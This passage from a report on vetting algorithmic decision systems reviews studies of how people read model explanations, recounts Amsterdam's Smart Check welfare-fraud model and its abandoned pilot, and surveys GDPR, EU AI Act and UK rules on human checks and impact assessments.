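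The explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but not when it had a bar for college. In both versions, people who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than did people who saw none. Those who saw the gender bar were therefore more likely than people without explanations to call the model unfair and to follow its predictions.

Participants' comments suggest how this happened. When the bar for a women's college pointed towards late repayment, some participants treated the model's bias as a fact about the college and wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good one. Another participant, who already knew that the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

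Explanations also made participants more accurate. The researchers had built the gap between men and women into the repayment records, so anyone who followed the bias matched those records more closely. A lender that tracked only accuracy would have judged the bar charts a success.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had accepted women at about two-thirds the rate of men, and that decision-makers should keep this ratio above 80 per cent. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table compares their second set of answers with their first.

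| What participants learned | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| The bias, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change |
| The bias and the colleges' link with women, without explanations | Not tested | More people called the model unfair, but their decisions were no fairer |
| The bias, with explanations | They accepted more women, but the gap did not clearly narrow | They rated the model less fair, and the gap narrowed |
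| The bias and the colleges' link with women, with explanations | Not tested | More people called the model unfair, and the gap narrowed |

The bottom two rows show improvements from a starting point that the explanations had made worse. Goyal and colleagues also compared participants who had both explanations and disclosures with participants who had neither and saw only a plain list of applicants. The first group recognised the bias more often but decided no more fairly, so disclosure seems only to have repaired the damage from the explanations' bar charts. In every condition, people somewhat narrowed the model's gap between men and women.

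Part of the difficulty came from the task. Participants who wanted to treat women more fairly had to pick which women to accept without seeing the whole pool of applicants. One recognised Bryn Mawr as a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating. Others forgot which colleges were which. A design committee could take the college out of the model and count again, instead of correcting decisions one applicant at a time.

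People who notice a bias may not correct it well. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected characteristics made people override the system more often, even when this made the results less fair.

### Finding faults in the data

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes an exercise with eleven data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers gave them a model that used American census records to predict who had earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and built six common problems into the exercise. Each participant examined the model with one of two programs. One drew the curves of an additive model, and the other calculated Shapley values.

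| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The records were too old for present use | 10 |
| A few wrong predictions were not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| An average replaced missing ages | 4 |
| Two features held the same information | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands replaced exact working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, and the scoring was generous. The researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. In ordinary work, nobody would have told participants which features to check. However, most of them did not know the dataset, and a team that works with its own records every day might find more.

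To test missing ages, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average for everyone, which made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. One participant noticed the jump but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants were also confident that they understood the charts, rating their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some said they trusted the programs because so many other people used them.

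Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and ready-made charts. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the group with correct charts did. Few people in either group voiced a suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not. People who read the charts accurately, or who had worked with machine learning for longer, were more reluctant to do so.

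The curves were easier to read than the Shapley charts, but only about 2 per cent of respondents could accurately explain the scale on a chart of a single feature's effect, and nearly half did not understand it at all. An office that chooses a readable model still has to make sure its reviewers understand it.

### A simpler test of the same fault

Neither part of that research tested people without an explanation program, so it could not show whether the programs helped. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) included such people in a test on the missing ages. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers to look at scatter plots of 1,000 cases and say whether the data contained the fault. Everyone practised on 15 examples and learned the right answers, then took a test with 15 more.

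| What the plots showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 67% |
| Effects from an additive model | 64% |
| LIME, which imitates the model near one case with a simpler model | 48% |
| The model's predictions only | 41% |

With a suitable explanation, people without training in data science found the fault about two times in three. This isn't directly comparable with the data scientists' 4 out of 11, because the crowd workers were looking for one known fault and could get half the answers right by guessing. Each group had only 20 people, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to put down to chance.

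The best explanation for one question can be useless for another. Chen and colleagues asked another 80 workers whether a person's score would go up if one feature increased. A committee might well ask the same kind of question about the benefit score, such as whether one more missed appointment would count against a claimant. Workers shown LIME explanations did best, answering 69 per cent correctly. Those shown Shapley values were right 41 per cent of the time, and those shown effects from an additive model 46 per cent, no better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues had already warned that increasing a feature with a positive Shapley value does not necessarily raise the score. The office's reviewers don't need to guess, because an analyst can add a missed appointment to the record and run the model again, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's inputs.

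### When an explanation replaces the work

A later experiment suggests that explanation programs can make experts worse at understanding a model. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave the census data to 119 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-five had only an ordinary programming notebook, and the others also had one of four explanation programs. All answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income.

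People without an explanation program got 59 per cent of the answers right, compared with 41 to 44 per cent in the other four groups. They also spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others spent three to five. The researchers think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a clear chart gives them one quickly. Two of the programs let users change a person's details and watch the prediction change. The researchers had hoped this would make people think harder, but it took more effort and did not increase the number of correct answers.

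The design of the test may exaggerate the effect. Some of the wrong options matched what a hasty reader would see on the charts, and people without a program had fewer charts to misread. They also opened more hints than people with simple charts. But the hints cannot fully explain their higher scores, because people with the interactive programs opened at least as many and still scored lower.

Showing people more of a model can also make them less critical of it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether people could see how it worked. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people could predict the model's output more easily when it had few features, but neither the number of features nor seeing how the model worked affected how willing they were to follow it. Too much transparency could even lead them to follow the model when it made a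 mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A reviewer who can see every weight may therefore be less likely to question an absurd score.

### From single cases to a design review

The people in these studies all worked differently from a design committee, which can have figures for whole groups, more time and colleagues to argue with. In the loan experiment, participants judged one applicant at a time. Respondents to the later bail survey judged inputs in general, but took an average of 5.2 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire. The eleven data scientists came closest to working as a committee would, because they examined an entire model, but they worked alone and their verdicts had no consequences.

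The evidence is best for group figures. Before testing any people on the missing ages, Chen and colleagues trained a computer program to answer the same question from the same information. The program was right 65 per cent of the time when given the additive model's effects for one case, 88 per cent of the time with 10 cases, and every time with 100. A single file therefore contains little sign of this fault, however carefully people study it. The crowd workers had plots of 1,000 cases, which contained enough information to detect the fault, but they still missed it in about a third of their answers.

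Participants in the loan experiment became better at recognising the proxy after the researchers told them how differently the model treated men and women and which colleges were linked to women. The participants did not discover either fact themselves, so a committee should have the rate of flags for each group, and a list of the inputs most closely linked to group membership, before it discusses anything.

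Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. The most accurate group in the 2024 experiment was also the slowest, but nobody had told the other groups to hurry. A committee with a month to review the benefit score could still spend only four minutes on each chart. Members might do better if they had to sketch the curve they expected for each feature before seeing the real one. A similar step has helped people who review outputs, but these experiments did not test it with charts of a model.

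They also did not compare groups with individuals, but the data scientists' results allow a rough estimate of what a group might gain. Four of the eleven noticed the missing ages, so a random team of three would include at least one of those four 79 per cent of the time. Only one person noticed that an employer appeared under three names, so the figure for that fault is 27 per cent. The team would catch the fault only if whoever noticed it mentioned it and the others listened. A confident colleague could easily end the discussion by saying that the jump at 38 makes sense.

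People who know the records may also have an advantage, but these researchers did not measure it. For example, the people who typed in the ages would know what they did when one was missing. The bail survey gives slight evidence that people with direct experience judge inputs differently, but it did not test whether they find more faults.

The benefits office could test its own committee. An analyst could plant several faults in a copy of the design file, such as a proxy, a badly filled gap and a feature that staff record only after an investigation, and count how many the members find. The analyst could give only half the members the figures for each group. The office would learn more about its committee from this test than from any of these experiments, but only for the kinds of fault that the analyst planted.

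## Amsterdam's attempt to examine a welfare model before using it

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Officials chose the inputs carefully, consulted benefit recipients and tested the model for bias before it scored any live application. They then ran a pilot, found new biases and dropped the model.

Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city handed over its models and documents soon after a public records request in January 2023. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and sent back totals, which Lighthouse had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences were too small to change the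 findings. Few public systems get even this much outside scrutiny, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

### The purpose, the inputs and the label

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

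Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that people must repay any excess benefits they receive, and that the aim was to keep them out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

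The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalized additive model, so that staff could understand it. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, number of recorded addresses and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out sex, nationality and, eventually, age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

In the Dutch law journal article *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) judge that Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam and explained its choice of variables. But they could not tell why the city wanted to use machine learning, or why it had not considered simple written rules, which are even easier to explain. They also point out that even a readable model can be only partly understood. An official can see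 that a feature added points, but the number of points comes from statistics that an applicant could hardly dispute. Leaving out postcodes reduces the problem of proxies but does not end it, because every feature correlates with protected characteristics to some degree.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", a judgement the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city says it consulted groups including the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. The lab's director, Sennay Ghebreab, warns that a model trained on such records can inherit caseworkers' past biases.

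### The people who were consulted

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Officials also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.

In autumn 2021, about two years after work on the model began, the developers presented its purpose, data and variables to the Participation Council and answered questions. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the members considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent,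 so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

The developers reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that might cause bias. This answered the complaint about year of birth, but no change to the variables could answer the argument about the 3 per cent, which concerned the project's purpose. The members could get a variable removed but had no power to stop the model. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says "we distrusted it from the start". If both are right, the city could have learned of this opposition in 2019, before it had a model to defend.

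Elected politicians had even less say at this stage. The city council heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials then planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

Surveys in the United States and Britain suggest that distrust like the Participation Council's extends beyond its members. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people about AI systems that decide welfare claims faster than officials but wrongly reject more people. In the first survey, Americans rated 36 combinations of time saved and additional wrongful rejections on a scale from 0 (definitely prefer a public servant) to 100 (definitely prefer the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each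 week saved. Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale.

The British survey found a similar gap, 5.7 points, between people who received Universal Credit and people who did not. Half the respondents predicted the other group's answers and earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Claimants' predictions were nearly right on average. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, and those who had once claimed other benefits or who knew a claimant were no more accurate. Telling people they could appeal to a human official made no clear difference to their preferences.

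In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Officials may therefore be wrong to assume that applicants want a quick answer above all, and imagining what applicants want seems a poor substitute for asking them.

These gaps are modest, and the surveys cover wrongful rejections, not wrongful investigations. The findings support putting claimants on a committee but don't show how much power claimants should have. Most of the public might well accept a system that most claimants would refuse.

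### The first test and the choice of a fairness measure

The developers tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. This was a full examination because the team could still change anything and knew the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias.

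The city first had to decide what would count as bias. It chose to compare the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, which it considered too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the assessment of bias depended on this choice.

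| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The figure was 70 per cent using the false alarm rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order. Dutch applicants fared worse under the final measure.

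The city's measure can show two groups as equally treated even when innocent people in them face different risks of being flagged. The figures imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city would have called the result fair. But a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 26 per cent chance of being flagged (14/53), compared with 35 per cent for a non-Dutch applicant (14/40). The city's choice is defensible as a way to share a burden between communities, but it gives less protection to individuals who filled in the form correctly.

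The model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city then examined its caseworkers by the same measure. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace.

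### Changing the weight of old cases

The model had never used nationality, so the developers could not fix this by deleting it. They instead changed how much each old case counted in training, a method known as reweighting. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the archive has 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. An analyst multiplies the 40 by 1.25 and the other 60 Western cases by 0.83, so that each set counts as 50. For non-Western applicants, the multipliers are reversed. Half of each group in the weighted archive is then worth investigating, so a feature that helped the model only by revealing nationality no longer helps. This corrects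 the original difference if it came from prejudiced investigations, but if the difference was real, the model learns from deliberately altered data.

The method worked in tests by the city's measure. The model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in an internal test it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took the result as permission to continue.

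The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected from how these measures are calculated. Full-time parents already had a higher false alarm rate than other applicants, and that gap widened after the reweighting. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, even though parents had also scored high in Rotterdam.

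Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, warned officials about such side effects in a letter before the pilot. He argued that a model that treated migrants fairly on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this would be hard to detect. The pilot was small enough to make detection difficult, as it covered nearly 1,600 applications. Five characteristics with two values each, such as sex and parenthood, divide applicants into 32 groups, which leaves about 50 applications per group, only some of which would be wrongly flagged.

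The city nevertheless described the model optimistically in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register. It wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assessed applications better than staff did. The city based both claims on tests with old applications.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the model to screen real applications. The register gives the dates as April to July, openresearch.amsterdam as April to August, and Lighthouse as June to August. One investigator checked whether a flagged application deserved attention, a second investigated it, and an official from another department made the decision. Staff received training to counter automation bias and could refer applications that the model had not flagged.

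The direction of the bias now reversed.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost equal | Men more often |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch more often | Women 22% more often |

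The strength of the evidence in the last row depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would mean 80 men and 98 women, a difference that could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the figures would be 240 and 293, which would be hard to explain by chance.

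Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. Its *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model no more effective than caseworkers. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

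The journalists' accounts also disagree on what the city could compare. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, making a comparison impossible. If Lighthouse is right, the city had only older records to compare the pilot with, and neither verdict on performance is very secure. A pilot in which caseworkers independently screened the same applications would have settled the matter.

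In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning concedes that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city council discussed the evaluation and agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

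### Whether more work would have saved it

Lighthouse thinks one fault was easy to fix. The pilot produced far more wrong flags relative to missed cases than the earlier tests, which suggests that the threshold was too low. This is unsurprising given the training data. Among Dutch applicants in those data, the original model flagged about 44 per cent of those who deserved an investigation and 26 per cent of those who did not. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 applicants deserved an investigation, the model would flag 31 of them and about 240 of the other 930. It would send 271 people to investigators, compared with about 70 flagged by caseworkers, and nearly nine in ten of the 271 would have done nothing wrong.

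These are not the pilot's results, and the reweighted model may have done better. But the calculation shows why a threshold that seems reasonable in an archive full of suspicious cases can fail among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but that would not have made the model much better at telling faulty applications from sound ones. It separated the two weakly, with a detection rate of 44 per cent and a false alarm rate of 26 per cent. Lighthouse also finds the reversed bias harder to explain than the excess of flags. Better labels might have helped with both problems, but the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of applicants to get them.

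De Zwart thinks the city used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on an idea that was bad to begin with, and that better engineering was not the answer. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubts that a government may judge people by predictions drawn from past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a related argument about such systems in general. Equal error rates would not make a system just if people still could not understand or contest what it did to them, and audits and consultations during design do not provide a right of appeal.

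De Zwart's argument about usefulness seems the strongest, since even the city's favourable account offers little evidence of a large gain. The argument about unequal treatment also applies to human decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own test had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated and says her group had always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to address rising living costs and the paperwork that recipients face. De Zwart suggests an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

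The outcome could also count as a success for oversight. The city set a condition, tested whether the model met it, and stopped when it failed, after a few months and about 1,600 applications, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for years. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". But the model had passed the examinations before launch, and the decisive evidence came from people who were already applying for welfare. Of the groups consulted, only the one that included benefit recipients is known to have asked for a halt beforehand.

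According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, a standard that no model could meet and that the caseworkers had already failed. Bodaar now says of using AI to assess applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

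## Legal duties to examine a system before it is used

Amsterdam itself chose the tests for Smart Check and decided when to stop. A less careful organisation may do only what the law requires, so it matters who has a legal duty to examine a system before launch, who else sees the result, and who can prevent the launch. In Europe and North America, the law is generally stricter about having a person check decisions than inputs.

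### A person in each decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects, whether they are made by hand-written scoring rules or machine learning. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA had only supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so a supplier cannot always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to its customer.

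In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings were too low, which left those drivers with no earnings through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

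Uber disputes part of this account. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report on Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. That figure excludes deactivations for suspected fraud and those in other years. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum.

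The case also shows how slow enforcement can be, as the fine came six years after the drivers complained. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the French regulator received the complaint in 2020 and passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." An employee with the power to overrule the software would have met that demand, even if nobody had asked whether customer ratings are a fair input. Passengers may mark a driver down for an accent or a traffic jam, and an employee who sees only the average rating cannot tell when this has happened.

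In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that national governments' compromise draft appeared to drop this change.

### Impact assessments under the GDPR

Other parts of the GDPR apply earlier. Under Article 25, an organisation must build data protection into a system while deciding how the system will work, for instance by leaving out data it does not need. Under Article 35, it must complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One example in the article is systematic scoring that leads to serious decisions.

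The organisation that wants the system carries out the assessment. It has to explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. It must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and, "where appropriate", the people affected. The invented benefits office would therefore have to explain why it needs to know that somebody has moved. But Article 35 does not expressly require it to calculate how often the score wrongly flags each group, and many offices could complete the assessment without doing so.

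Nobody outside the organisation has to see the assessment unless a high risk remains after the safeguards. In that case the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which has up to 14 weeks to reply and can ban the processing. An organisation that considers its safeguards good enough does not have to consult the authority, and the GDPR does not oblige it to publish anything. The maximum fine for skipping the assessment is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaking Article 22. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines.

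A stricter rule applies to airline passengers' records, which an EU directive lets authorities compare with "pre-determined" criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. In June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains, the Court of Justice ruled that this wording excludes machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. People therefore have to set the criteria and weights before the authorities screen any passengers. The ruling interprets a directive on passenger data and does not bind a welfare office, but it is the court's clearest requirement that people control the criteria in advance.

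### The AI Act before and after launch

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14, "Human oversight", concerns the people who monitor a system while it is running. The provider, which develops the system, must build it so that these people can interpret its output, guard against automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. A benefit-scoring system with a clear screen and a working stop button could satisfy Article 14 even if it used a questionable rule, such as adding three points to a person's score for moving house.

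Other articles direct attention to what happens beforehand.

| Article | Who acts | What they must do | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks and test the system against limits set in advance | Before sale or first use, then throughout the system's life | Authorities, on request |
| 10, data | Provider | Examine the data's origin, meaning, suitability and possible bias | During development | Authorities, on request |
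| 11, documentation | Provider | Record the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise | Before sale or first use | Authorities, on request |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Make it possible for people to monitor and stop the system | During development, for use after launch | The people who run the system |
| 27, rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Describe who may come to harm, how, and what safeguards exist | Before first use | The national authority, and the public in summary if the deployer is a public authority |

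Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to covering the questions an examiner should ask about labels and inputs. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10*, covers how staff labelled and cleaned the data, why an organisation originally collected personal data, and what the provider assumes the data measure. A provider that trained a model on the label "investigation found an error" would have to state what it takes that label to mean. If these rules had applied to the American software that judged patients' health by their medical costs, its provider would have had to state in the file that it was built to predict costs, but somebody would still have had to see why that was a problem.

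Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool has no such duty. The assessment does not have to list the system's features, but the deployer must take account of the information the provider has given it. The deployer must send the results to the national authority but does not have to wait for approval.

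*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities can require more rigorous scrutiny before a public body uses a system. If that is right, a national parliament could require cities to get an outside body's approval before using a welfare model. The duties on providers, by contrast, are the same throughout the EU.

For most high-risk uses, providers certify their own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect a system before launch. Authorities can order the withdrawal of a system that breaks the rules. Providers that break their main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. These fines do not apply to breaches of Article 27, so each country has to set its own penalties for a missing rights assessment.

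### Dates and gaps in the AI Act

The duties in the table do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

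| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems in listed fields, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

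A city that launches a welfare model in November 2027 can run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply, although the GDPR applies throughout. A significant redesign would make the duties apply sooner, which gives a cautious manager a reason not to redesign a faulty model.

The AI Act also leaves out some simple systems. Its definition covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because a person wrote the rule "divide annual income by 26". DUO's three criteria for visiting students at home would probably fall outside it too. These systems are some of the easiest to examine, but that did not make them less harmful.

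The new Article 4a, introduced by the Omnibus, already helps organisations that, like DUO, lack the data to test a system for ethnic bias. It allows both providers and deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

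Article 4a permits but does not require deployers to run such a test. Its first condition also favours less intrusive methods. An agency that can get totals from a statistics office, as DUO eventually did, would find it hard to argue that it also needs the individual records.

### Guidance for people who design human checks

In March 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about what a real human check requires. Under the draft, as PPC Land summarises it, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. Whether they can do so depends largely on the system's designers.

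In 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for the EU's own institutions. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends testing how staff decide without the system's help. An institution has to arrange most of this before launch for it to work on the first day.

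The checklist defines human oversight as measures taken during and after a system's operation, but it warns that oversight cannot replace sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", so if investigators had to dismiss 60 of every 100 flags, offices could disagree about whether that was ordinary screening or a failed design. The EDPS also says the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance.

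### Britain after the 2026 reform

British law now permits more automated decisions than EU law. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced the old Article 22. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which let people get information about the decision, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets ministers specify further what counts as meaningful involvement.

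*Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, examines how employers apply this definition. Most of the employers it covers believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions. In one case study, software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. A successful candidate and a rejected one in the same recruitment round can therefore have different legal rights, because a person properly considered only one of them.

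Some employers' managers and psychologists had also helped to design the scoring models. The ICO decided that this alone does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision and cannot alter a particular person's result. This is a sensible reading of a rule about taking decisions, and it stops employers from presenting a design meeting as a review of every candidate. But under this reading, an employer gains nothing under Article 22A by examining a model's inputs carefully. The duty to examine them has to come from another requirement, such as the impact assessment, which British law has kept.

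Public bodies may also have a duty to examine a system before they use it under the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with the selection, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

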